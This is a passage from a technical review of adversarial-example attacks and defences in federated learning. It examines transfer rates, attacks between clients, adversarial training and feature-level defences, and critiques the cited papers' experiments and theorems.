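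The FGSM and PGD attacks may have differed in strength. The paper's description of PGD has no projection step, so ten steps of size 0.5 could move a reading up to ten times as far as one FGSM step of the same size. In a further experiment, nine of the 19 households trained on perturbed data, and the test data were clean. This is a poisoning attack, so the results do not show how either kind of model responds to evasion.

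### Transfer between the two kinds of network

Li, Gao and Wang also measured the transfer rate of attacks from a source network to a victim network. They considered only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that the source network misclassified after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the victim also misclassified after the attack. They had stopped training all networks at matched clean accuracy.

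| Source → victim | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet200, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised → centralised | 91.48% | 68.19% | 83.13% |
| Centralised → federated | 71.94% | 56.59% | 54.00% |
| Federated → centralised | 97.67% | 71.84% | 86.74% |
| Federated → federated | 99.83% | 76.32% | 95.60% |

The federated victim looked robust only when the attacker used a centralised source network. When the attacker also trained a federated network, it was the most vulnerable victim in every column. The protection therefore comes from a mismatch between the two networks, which an attacker can remove by using a federated source.

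A first-order calculation helps to explain the lopsided rates. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, and θ the angle between it and the source network's gradient. A short perturbation of ℓ2 length ε along the source's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

In a white-box attack, the source and victim gradients are the same, so cos θ is 1. When the gradients are perpendicular, the loss hardly changes. The angle between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network is the source, so it cannot explain why ResNet-50 attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred at 97.67% from the federated network to the centralised one but at 71.94% in the other direction. To first order, that gap must come from how steeply each victim's loss rises relative to its margin, which would make the federated network less sensitive. But PGD takes ten steps, so the gap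 may instead arise because perturbations from a federated source remain effective further from the original image.

Li, Gao and Wang also offer a theorem to explain the lower transfer to federated victims. It gives a lower bound on cos θ that is smaller for federated training. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and a nearly linear model, neither of which fits a convolutional network. Even if both assumptions held, a smaller lower bound would not prove that transfer is weaker, since cos θ could be 0.9 for federated training with a bound of 0.2, and 0.5 for centralised training with a bound of 0.4.

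The theorem also cannot be right as printed. Its lower bound on the cosine grows in proportion to the number of training steps and eventually exceeds 1, the largest value a cosine can take. The error comes from the proof's claim that a weighted squared distance between two sets of weights is at least the product of their lengths. This fails when the two sets are identical, because the distance is then zero but the product is not. The measured transfer rates do not depend on this proof.

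### Data skew and the number of clients averaged

Li, Gao and Wang tested what makes a federated model harder to attack with adversarial examples transferred from a centralised network, varying one condition of the federated training at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between each condition and the transfer rate. A negative value means that the transfer rate fell as the condition increased.

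| Condition | ResNet-50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet α (higher means more similar clients) | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Largest number of classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Largest number of classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Variation in the size of clients' datasets | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Number of clients averaged per round | −0.79 | −0.83 |

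Transfer fell when more clients shared the data, when the server averaged more clients' models, and when each client had fewer classes. For the small network, the correlations with α and with dataset size were indistinguishable from zero. The effect of skew therefore depends on the architecture and on how the experimenter creates it.

The effect of averaging is harder to explain. Averaging more clients in a round usually brings the update closer to what all the clients together would have produced, so one might expect the network to resemble a centralised one more and the attack to transfer better. The theorem supports this expectation, because its lower bound on cos θ rises with the number of clients averaged. Li, Gao and Wang argue instead that the average of n independently trained models has an error whose variance falls as 1/n. That holds for averaging the models' predictions, whereas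 FedAvg averages weights, and its clients start every round from the same weights.

Experiments with separately trained networks partly test the effect of data skew. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, divided CIFAR-10 among three, five or seven participants. Each participant trained its own network, and the group classified an image by averaging the networks' probabilities. Transfer attacks left 60%, 70% and 74% of labels unchanged, respectively, with IID data, and 61%, 69% and 75% with skewed data. The effect of skew was not significant in a regression (p = 0.855).

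This is consistent with the ResNet-50 result, because the skew was mild (α = 0.9) and the weights were not averaged. Skew might reduce transfer in federated training by changing the averaged weights, which cannot happen when the networks stay separate.

Splitting the training data can make networks more resistant to transfer attacks even without skew. Zimmer and Karame attacked groups of seven networks with perturbations computed on ten source networks trained with default settings. The attack changed the label of nearly every image when each of the seven had trained on all of CIFAR-10. When each had trained on a separate IID seventh of the data, it left 63% of labels unchanged, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96% to 86%. Some of this resistance probably came from differences between the victims and the source networks, as with Li, Gao and Wang's federated victims.

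### Partial data and outdated copies

A client may not see the final weights. Li, Gao and Wang point out that the company behind a phone app can encrypt the model and its communication with the server, leaving a malicious user with only the data on the phone. They therefore tested a group of clients who behave normally during training and later pool their data to train a substitute network.

A substitute model trained centrally on one client's data achieved a transfer rate of only 2.5% against the federated ResNet-50. The rate rose to 57.7% with data from ten clients and 83.9% with data from 30, but fell to 68.9% with data from all 100. Li, Gao and Wang suggest that a substitute trained on few images is too inaccurate to resemble the victim, whereas with plentiful data the difference between centralised and federated training becomes the main obstacle. In support of this, the transfer rate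 of a substitute trained by federated learning kept rising as the data grew, reaching 99%. A random division of the data among clients that differed from the victim's worked equally well (p = 0.393).

With AutoAttack, a stronger attack, data from three of the 100 clients was enough to achieve a transfer rate above 80%. Images from the same distribution that were not used to train the victim worked less well, and a substitute model trained on CIFAR-100 was ineffective. An attacker who contributed to the training data therefore has an advantage over one who only has similar data.

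Clients who do see the weights may keep a copy from an earlier round. Li, Gao and Wang tested copies saved after 20, 40 and 60 epochs of a run that ended at about 75. Attacks computed on these copies transferred to the final network at rates of 90.0%, 91.5% and 94.7%, so an attacker would have lost little by leaving the training early. They describe the run as federated, but it may have been centralised, because it is measured in epochs and the white-box rate listed beside it is the same as the rate between two centralised networks.

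*The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) studied three clients that trained a network with six convolutional layers on brain scans or images of lymph-node tissue. The clients had different data and added random noise to their weights before sending them to the server. Perturbations that fooled the attacking client's own network still fooled the other clients' networks in 75% to 91% of cases.

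Darzi and colleagues then let the attacker start from a perturbation that had built up over the last five or ten global models. This raised PGD's transfer rate on all three datasets, most on scans of glioma, a type of brain tumour, where it rose from 74.9% to 83.6%. Results for FGSM were mixed, and its rate on the tissue images fell from 90.7% to about 85%.

Darzi and colleagues also report that a single step from this starting point outperformed 40 ordinary PGD steps, for example by 63.9% to 33.0% on scans of meningioma, another brain tumour. The test conditions favoured the new method, because each PGD step could change a pixel by only 0.001. Forty steps could therefore move a pixel at most 0.04 from its random starting point, under a budget of 0.05, while the stored perturbation could already be at that limit. The study shows that clients can attack one another, but it did not include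 a matching centralised network, so it does not show that pooling the data would have been safer.

### Attacks between clients

When every client uses the same final network, an attack by one client on another is a white-box attack. Kim, Madaan and colleagues measured how much protection clients gain, and how much accuracy they lose, when their networks differ. Their experiments used 40 clients with non-IID data and MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network designed for phones.

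They compared three training methods: FedAvg, in which all clients shared one network; local training, in which each client learned from its own data alone; and FedEM, a form of personalised federated learning. FedEM assumes that each client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions, three in this case. The clients jointly train one network for each distribution, and each client combines the three outputs in its own proportions.

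Each client attacked all the others with ten steps of PGD. For comparison, an outsider computed attacks on a separate network trained with FedAvg from a different random start.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by another client | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, local | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
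| CelebA (faces), FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA, local | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CelebA, FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose as clean accuracy fell. Local training withstood the attacks best, but its clean accuracy of 38% makes it of little use. FedEM fell in between on both measures on CIFAR-10, while on CelebA it was more robust than FedAvg and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Keeping the FedAvg weights secret would hardly have helped on CIFAR-10, where the outsider's attacks left only 2% of images correctly classified.

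The first two columns differ in the images used as well as in the perturbation, because Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's images but attacked with the attacker's. A locally trained victim might misclassify many of the attacker's images even without perturbation, because it has seen few examples of their classes, so its resistance could be higher than the table suggests. The attacks were also strong. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 budget of 4.5 was about 2.6 times the ℓ2 norm of the largest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

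Adversarial perturbations transferred between clients less often when the clients' networks differed more. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes. For perturbed images, this distance averaged 0 under FedAvg, 4.5 under FedEM and 24.0 under local training. Clients' loss gradients were also least alike under local training.

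The same pattern appeared when clients continued to train a finished FedAvg network on their own data. Longer training made the network more resistant to attacks from other clients, until overfitting reduced its clean accuracy. With less skewed data, FedEM clients became more alike, and their resistance fell. An attacker can partly overcome the differences between clients by working with other clients. Perturbations that combined information from several clients' networks succeeded more often against FedEM.

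Adversarial training changed the results considerably. These are the CIFAR-10 figures when clients used perturbed images for half of their training data.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack by another client | Accuracy under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Local | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| FedEM | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Under FedAvg, outside attacks lowered accuracy by three points, but an attack by another client could lower it by 50. Testing only outside attacks would have missed this larger loss. Personalisation raised accuracy under attack by another client from 30% to 48%, but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. On CelebA, it raised accuracy under attack from 18% to 35% without lowering clean accuracy. Combining many clients' networks no longer helped the attacker much, because adversarial training had made all three underlying networks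 more resistant to attack.

### Class distributions and a bound on transfer

Measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that clients with similar data should find it easier to attack one another. Xiong and colleagues try to derive this for FedProx, in which each client keeps its own version of the model and a penalty of strength μ pulls that version towards the server's weights.

Let A be the attacker and V the victim, with weights w_A and w_V, and let L_A and L_V be the losses of their networks on the same perturbed image. If moving the weights by a distance of 1 can change the loss by at most ι, then

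|L_A − L_V| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

Both clients begin a round with the same weights, so any distance between them arises during that round's local steps. The derivation follows it from step to step. Each step adds a new difference because the clients have different mixes of classes, and it also stretches or shrinks the existing difference by a factor b. After m steps with learning rate η and gradients no larger than G, the result is

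‖w_A − w_V‖ ≤ η · D · G · (1 + b + b² + … + bᵐ⁻¹), with b = 1 − ημ + ηγ

Here γ limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and D is the distance between the clients' class distributions.

The theorem printed by Xiong and colleagues differs from this in two ways. First, it adds the sum over the steps to the class distance, although the derivation multiplies them. Only the product makes sense, because with addition two clients with identical class mixes would still have a large bound. Second, it defines the class distance as the absolute value of the summed differences between the two clients' class shares. This is always zero, because each client's shares add up to 1. The distance has to be the sum of the absolute differences, as in the experiments. For a client with 50% cats and 50% dogs and another with 90% cats and 10% dogs, D is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

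The formula implies that limiting client drift can make attacks transfer more reliably. With η = 0.01, γ = 5 and 100 local steps, the sum in brackets is about 2,610 without a penalty and 100 with μ = 5. The penalty makes the bound 26 times smaller, so the attacker's and victim's losses must be closer together.

A small bound on the difference between two networks' losses can guarantee that an attack transfers from one to the other. Suppose the bound is 1 and a perturbed image has a loss of 5 on the attacker's network. Its loss on the victim's network is then at least 4, so the victim gives the correct class a probability of at most exp(−4), or 1.8%. With ten classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the victim misclassifies the image.

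The bound is only an upper limit, so the true difference in loss may be close to zero even when D and the bound are large. The attack may then work perfectly, so the theorem does not prove that clients with different data are safe from one another. The theorem also assumes that images of one class look alike at every client. If one client had photographs of cats and dogs and another had sketches of them in the same proportions, D would be zero and the bound would wrongly imply that the two clients' weights were identical.

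The experiments are better evidence that differences between clients matter. Xiong and colleagues trained VGG-11 and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients. Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the attacker's and the victim's weights increased. The gap in loss tended to grow with the class distance, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. These correlations are moderate, so class mix is only one influence on transfer.

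However, differences between clients offered no practical protection in the main tests. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, undefended FedProx networks classified fewer than 1% of the attacked images correctly, whether the data were IID or non-IID.

### A defence that filters the image

Xiong and colleagues combine adversarial training with a filter at the network's input. The filter treats the image as a matrix and splits it into a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a singular value that gives its strength. A learned mask then changes these strengths before the image is reassembled. For example, if an image consisted of patterns with strengths of 50, 10 and 1, a mask of 1, 1 and 0 would remove the faintest. The mask is meant to weaken the patterns that attacks rely on and keep those that show what the image contains.

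The following results are for VMI-FGSM, a many-step attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Network | Adversarial training alone | With the filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG-11 | 81.6% (93.5%) | 83.3% (92.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, IID | Wide residual network | 80.6% (86.0%) | 83.9% (86.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | VGG-11 | 47.5% (86.1%) | 52.6% (83.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Wide residual network | 47.5% (74.5%) | 56.7% (77.5%) |
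| SVHN, IID | VGG-11 | 43.1% (95.7%) | 48.7% (95.7%) |
| SVHN, IID | Wide residual network | 54.9% (95.7%) | 56.5% (95.5%) |
| SVHN, non-IID | VGG-11 | 27.6% (93.6%) | 29.0% (94.1%) |
| SVHN, non-IID | Wide residual network | 23.5% (90.8%) | 25.2% (92.0%) |

The filter raised accuracy in every row, by 1.3 to 9.3 points, and results were similar for three other attacks. Most of the protection came from adversarial training, which raised accuracy from below 1% to between 23% and 82%. Skewed (non-IID) data sharply reduced that protection. On CIFAR-10, it lowered VGG-11's clean accuracy by seven points and its accuracy under attack by 34 points.

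For the IID settings, Xiong and colleagues also list results for centralised networks, which they treat as an upper limit. On SVHN, the centralised VGG-11 scored 90.2% and the defended federated one 48.7%. On CIFAR-10, the federated wide residual network scored slightly higher than the centralised one, at 83.9% against 83.8%. The SVHN gap may overstate the advantage of centralised training, because all these attacks came from a substitute network. If that substitute was a federated client's model, it would have resembled the federated targets more closely than it resembled the centralised network.

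## What adversarial training changes, centrally and across clients

Adversarial training replaces some or all of the images in a training batch with versions perturbed to raise the current network's loss. This defence can also be used to test whether perturbations cause errors by growing as they pass through the layers. If they do, a network trained this way should show less of that growth, at least in the directions that reduce the margin.

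### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run PGD on each image, for example ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
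3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and move the weights one step in the opposite direction.

The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a ten-step attack takes about 11 times as much computation as standard training.

To first order, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the gradient norm ‖g‖₁. Suppose a network could rely on one pattern with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, or on another with a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 20. With ε = 8/255, the attack reduces the margins to about −1.1 and 0.4. Adversarial training therefore favours the second pattern, whereas ordinary training favours the first because its margin is larger without an attack.

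Adversarial training minimises only the loss at the output, so it does not force every layer's gain to fall. An early layer can keep a high gain if a later layer cancels the change, as the smoothing filter cancels an alternating one. Under this explanation, total growth should fall relative to the margin, but the gain of any individual layer could rise or fall.

### Activation changes during training

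Few studies measure convolutional networks layer by layer before and after adversarial training. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) makes a related comparison on MNIST between a standard network and a robustly trained one. It computes guaranteed upper bounds on each network's gain in small regions around 20 random inputs, and counts how often PGD succeeds at the same radii. Each bound covers the whole network, so the comparison cannot show which layers changed.

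Nasir and colleagues give figures for each layer, but for a network that detects intrusions in computer traffic and has two dense hidden layers and no convolution. Between the first and last of 20 epochs of adversarial training, the change in activations relative to the clean activations fell from 0.156 to 0.125 in the first layer and from 0.172 to 0.114 in the second. The attack budget rose from 0.015 to 0.3 over the same epochs. If the changes were measured using the current budget, as the paper's algorithm specifies, the activations moved less under a much larger attack.

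The explanation predicts a fall, but the comparison is between an early and a late stage of the same training run. Without the same measurements from a normally trained network, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the adversarial images.

Nasir and colleagues also tried to penalise sensitive layers individually. They added this term to the training loss:

0.3 · (v₁S₁ + v₂S₂)

Here Sₗ is the relative activation change in layer l, and vₗ is a learned weight that starts at 1. The weights were supposed to grow for the more sensitive layers. But gradient descent minimises the loss, and since Sₗ is always positive, this term pushes vₗ down at every step. The weights ended at −19.3 and −19.1. When a weight is negative, a larger activation change lowers this term of the loss.

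We can also infer little about the layers from the final weights. Adam, the optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step if the weight's gradient keeps the same sign. At a rate of 0.001 and about 1,030 steps per epoch, both weights would have crossed zero near the end of the first epoch and reached about −19.6 after 20 epochs. The fall in activation change more likely came from the adversarial images and another term in the loss, which penalises the second layer's activation change with a fixed positive weight.

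Accuracy under PGD was 33.2%, against 28.7% for an earlier method without the layer scores. The adaptive weights gave the largest single gain in the paper's ablation, so they may help in some other way, or the code may differ from the printed formula. The PGD attack was also weak, because its ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature at most 0.1 from its random start, although the budget was 0.3. FGSM, which uses the full budget in one step, left accuracy lower, at 31.5%.

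The relative score can be computed for any layer, including convolutional ones, and a fixed positive weight would make it a real penalty. It may need to be computed separately for each channel, because an average over the whole layer could hide the few channels that caused most of the damage in Coppola and Lee's experiments. Nasir and colleagues' conclusion that early layers are the most vulnerable does not apply to convolutional networks, because it rests on two dense layers, and the second was the more sensitive at the start of training.

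### Limiting growth directly

Another way to test the explanation is to limit perturbation growth without adversarial training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does this by capping the singular values of the weight matrices during training. It compares two dense CIFAR-10 networks with about 45% clean accuracy. The upper bound on the whole network's gain was 15.2 for the capped network and 7,618.8 for the other.

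Larger perturbations were needed to fool the capped network, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the perturbation budget rose. The two networks had equal clean accuracy, so this is fairly good evidence that reducing how much perturbations can grow helps, although the networks were also trained with different optimisers.

Batch normalisation makes such caps less reliable in convolutional networks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) capped the gain of every convolution in a ResNet-18 at 1, but some convolutions still had a large gain when combined with the normalisation layer that followed. Lowering the cap further only raises the normalisation layer's own gain. The paper instead caps the combined gain of each convolution and its normalisation layer.

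*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the worst-case gain of a network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix has a norm above 1. This can happen even without nonlinear activations such as ReLUs. The theory predicts that a perturbation grows much more if it adds a new direction to the data than if it stays within the directions in which the inputs already vary. A penalty on measured activation changes would register such growth, unlike a cap on the weights alone.

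### One federated round

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) moved adversarial training to clients, in what they believed to be the first study of its kind. Each round follows FedAvg except for the local training. Each client draws a batch of N images, runs PGD on K of them using its own copy of the network, and updates that copy with the gradients from the K perturbed and N − K clean images. It repeats this for as many batches as the protocol allows.

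In the first tests, 51 clients held equal shares of the data. All took part in every round and perturbed half of each batch. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.8% (99.2%) | 90.9% (99.1%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.4% (89.3%) | 69.4% (88.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.6% (75.2%) | 35.6% (70.3%) |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, clients sent their updates after a single batch, so their models had little time to drift apart. The 11-point loss on Fashion-MNIST therefore probably has another cause, such as each client running its own copy of the Adam optimiser.

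A more realistic test used handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users, with three clients per round. Training failed to converge when clients perturbed half or all of each batch from the start. It converged when they perturbed 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300, reaching 33.7% accuracy under PGD and 72.3% on clean images. Centralised training reached 37.2% and 82.1%, but it also needed a warm-up, so federation was not the only source of instability. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and 40 restarts, lowered all these models' robust accuracy by a further 10% to 20%.

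### Why skewed data cost more

In ordinary federated training, client k computes its gradient at its own weights wₖ. In adversarial training, it also computes the perturbation from those weights, so its gradient is

∇L(wₖ, x + δ(wₖ), y)

As the clients' weights drift apart, the clients also begin to train on different perturbations, even if they hold the same images.

Skewed data add to the problem. Suppose one client has mostly images of cats and dogs, and another has mostly ships and trucks. The first client's network soon stops predicting "truck", so PGD mostly pushes its cats towards "dog". Training makes the network more resistant to that change but includes few cats pushed towards "truck". An attacker later computes perturbations on the averaged network, and these can differ from those used in any client's training.

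Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, measured the effect on accuracy with five clients, each making one pass over its data per round. In the skewed split of CIFAR-10, each client held 92% of the images of two classes and 2% of the images of every other class. The third network below was trained on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. The table again gives accuracy under PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets.

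| Data | CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | EMNIST, two convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 42% (75%) | 44% (75%) | 72% (84.5%) |
| Federated, IID | 42% (74.5%) | 44% (75%) | 72% (84%) |
| Federated, non-IID | 36% (67%) | 36% (68.5%) | 58% (84%) |

Dividing the data at random barely reduced robust accuracy, while skewed splits lowered it by 6 to 14 points. The 14-point drop was in the EMNIST network, whose clean accuracy did not noticeably change, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the loss. Xiong and colleagues' defended networks also lost much more robust accuracy than clean accuracy on skewed data.

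Adversarial training also needed more communication. On the skewed CIFAR-10 split, Network-in-Network converged in about 300 rounds with ordinary training and 800 with adversarial training. Since each training step takes about 11 times as much computation with the ten-step attack, the clients' total computation rises by a factor of about 29.

### Training with fewer rounds

Clients may need fewer communication rounds if they make more passes over their data in each round. Shah and colleagues found that this speeds up adversarial training at first, but that robust accuracy later falls. Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many passes per round and gradually reduces the number, for example by starting at 50 and halving it every five rounds. It also uses FedCurv, a penalty that pulls each client's weights towards those of the other clients, most strongly for the weights that matter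 most to the others' models.

With five clients and a limit of 50 rounds, the methods compared as follows on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, fixed number of passes | 67.1% | 27.8% |
| FedCurv, fixed number of passes | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| FedAvg, falling number of passes | 66.5% | 34.8% |
| FedDynAT | 66.6% | 35.3% |

The falling schedule accounts for most of the gain. The table may overstate the gain, because Shah and colleagues chose the fixed number of passes that gave the best clean accuracy, not the best robust accuracy. With 100 rounds, FedAvg reached 35.0% with a fixed number of passes, and FedDynAT reached 35.9%. But with ten clients, the gap at 100 rounds was still about eight points.

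Shah and colleagues compared the activations of two clients to see where their networks separated. They used SVCCA, a similarity score based on the directions in which two layers' activations are most strongly correlated. In Network-in-Network, which has nine convolutional layers, the first four stayed similar, and most of the separation occurred in layers five to eight. The separation was greater after 50 local passes than after 20, and greater with adversarial than with ordinary training, especially near the output.

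These results extend the findings of Luo, Chen and colleagues from a network with only two convolutional layers to a deeper one. They are consistent with the idea that client-specific attacks increase drift. But SVCCA, like CKA, does not measure a layer's gain, and the comparison covers only one pair of clients.

### Activation functions and shared data

The activation function affects how each unit passes on a perturbation. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 activation functions in a centralised ResNet-18 with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. These are some of the accuracies under FGSM.

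| Activation function | Fixed learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.0% | 50.7% |
| HardTanh | 58.5% | 47.6% |
| Softplus | 49.7% | 58.9% |
| SiLU | 38.9% | 45.5% |

The gain of a single unit does not explain this ranking. HardTanh limits its output to between −1 and 1, so no unit's output can change by more than 2, yet it did worse than ReLU, which has no upper limit. SiLU is smooth, and its slope never exceeds about 1.1, close to ReLU's maximum of 1, but it scored 29 points lower than ReLU at the fixed learning rate. Changing the learning rate also reversed the order of ReLU and Softplus.

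All these figures come from FGSM alone, a weaker test than PGD. Dang and colleagues also added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt a perturbation computed without it. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies of each image, so the 68% is probably well above the network's worst-case accuracy.

Dang and colleagues then moved to federated training, with five clients that each held two classes. They gave every client some images from a common pool containing all ten classes, and varied the percentage of the pool they shared. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 24.5% with no sharing to 50.9% with 10% shared and 54.8% with 40% shared. Clean accuracy rose from 26.7% to 62.4% and 70.1% at the same sharing levels. Most of the benefit came from the first 10%, though sharing images gives up part of the privacy that federated learning is meant to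 protect.

This method also scored higher under FGSM than CalFAT, which corrects for each client's class mix without sharing images. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra data. The study also tested PGD, C&W and DeepFool, but those scores are hard to interpret. With ten IID clients, for example, accuracy was 77% under PGD but 66.2% on clean images. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so the two figures are not comparable.

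### Training without a server

In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, the distributed networks were more robust than the centralised one, which seems to contradict the losses in federated training. Each participant exchanged weights directly with a few neighbours after every training step, without a server, using either diffusion or consensus. In diffusion, participants update their weights and then average them with their neighbours' weights. In consensus, they average first and then apply a gradient computed at the weights they had before averaging.

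The theory concerns how quickly training leaves a narrow minimum. With learning rate η and a local batch of B images, the average excess loss near a minimum after n steps is

- centralised: (η/B) · e(n)
- consensus or diffusion: (η/B) · e(n) + η² · f(n)

The factor e(n) comes from random differences between batches, and f(n) comes from disagreement between the participants. When the excess loss is larger, training leaves a narrow minimum sooner and is more likely to settle in a flat one. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a batch size of B = 128, η/B is about 0.0008 and η² is 0.01, so disagreement can matter more than batch noise. The result holds only for large batches and very small perturbation budgets.

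In the experiments, 16 participants trained a wide residual network on randomly divided CIFAR-10 images. The centralised network used batches of 16 × 128 = 2,048 images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| ℓ∞ budget | Optimiser | Centralised | Consensus | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | Without momentum | 61.0% (84.9%) | 71.9% (90.7%) | 70.7% (91.0%) |
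| 3/255 | With momentum | 70.4% (90.9%) | 71.8% (91.5%) | 72.1% (91.5%) |
| 8/255 | Without momentum | 35.9% (71.1%) | 45.2% (81.0%) | 44.5% (84.0%) |
| 8/255 | With momentum | 39.3% (75.7%) | 42.9% (85.2%) | 41.3% (76.5%) |

Momentum reduced consensus's lead from 10.9 to 1.4 points at the smaller budget and from 9.3 to 3.5 at the larger one. Much of the original lead therefore came from poor optimisation of the centralised network, which still had a high training error at 8/255 without momentum. The paper notes that the best centralised networks in earlier work, trained with smaller batches, reached about 51% at this budget.

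Flatness cannot explain the whole advantage either. At 8/255, diffusion sometimes produced a sharper network than centralised training and was still more robust.

These findings are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who found almost no loss when clients had IID data and made one pass over it per round. The networks without a server also had IID data, and they exchanged weights even more often. Small differences between participants may act as useful noise, whereas long local training on skewed data makes the networks diverge too much. The serverless study did not use skewed data, so it does not show that removing the server would prevent the losses from such training.

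### Perturbing the features inside the network

Standard adversarial training perturbs the pixels and leaves the optimiser to find out which layers to change. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedProphet*, act directly on what passes between layers. Their main aim was to save memory, since adversarial training works best with large networks that many phones cannot train whole. They divide a network into blocks, seven in the case of VGG-16, and the clients train these in order:

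1. Clients train the first block on perturbed images, with a temporary linear classifier attached to its output.
2. They freeze the block and use its output, called features, as the input to the second.
3. They add adversarial perturbations to these features while training the second block, and continue in this way to the last.

Clients with more memory can train several blocks at once.

The method relies on limiting how much each block's output can change. Suppose any pixel perturbation within ε changes the first block's output by at most ε₁, any change of up to ε₁ in the second block's input changes its output by at most ε₂, and so on. If every permitted change in the last block's input raises its loss by less than c, then every permitted pixel perturbation raises the whole network's loss by less than c.

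A low loss at the temporary classifier does not guarantee such a limit. If it maps 512 features to ten logits, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on its output. A perturbation could grow in those directions unnoticed and then affect the next block. Tang and colleagues therefore add (κ/2)‖z‖² to the loss, where z is the block's output, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss can rise by at most c and its gradient with respect to z has length G, the activation change satisfies

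‖Δz‖ ≤ G/κ + √(2c/κ + G²/κ²)

With G = 0 and c = 0.5, the limit is 1 when κ = 1 but 316 when κ = 0.00001. In the experiments, κ values of 0.0001 or more disrupted training, so the guaranteed limits remain loose.

The measured activation change is more informative because it gives direct evidence from a convolutional network that training can reduce the growth of a perturbation, although it was measured only at the first block. As κ rose to 0.00001, the change leaving that block fell slightly and robust accuracy rose slightly, which agrees with the explanation at low values of κ. At higher values, the change fell sharply, and the disruption there shows that suppressing the change too strongly also harms learning.

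The server also limits the size of the feature perturbations. After each block is finished, it collects the largest activation changes that the clients measured at the block's output. It sets the next block's perturbation budget to a multiple of their average, then raises or lowers that multiple during training to keep the ratio of clean to robust accuracy steady.

Tang and colleagues tested FedProphet with 100 clients, each holding about 80% of its data in a fifth of the classes. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD with a pixel budget of 8/255, with clean accuracy in brackets. Caltech-256 contains larger photographs in 256 classes.

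| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Caltech-256, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained together | 56.8% (79.7%) | 19.8% (46.6%) |
| FedProphet | 59.2% (77.8%) | 19.7% (45.0%) |
| FedProphet without adjustment of the feature budgets | 57.0% (79.0%) | 10.8% (60.0%) |

FedProphet roughly matched ordinary federated adversarial training while using 80% less memory. When a larger share of the clients had weak devices, its robust accuracy did not drop much on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.9% on Caltech-256. Adjusting the feature budgets nearly doubled robust accuracy on Caltech-256 but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

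## The errors that result

How a perturbation changes the logits determines the kind of error it causes. The network may give an attacked image the same label with less confidence, a different label by a narrow margin, or a wrong label with near certainty.

### Marginal and confident errors

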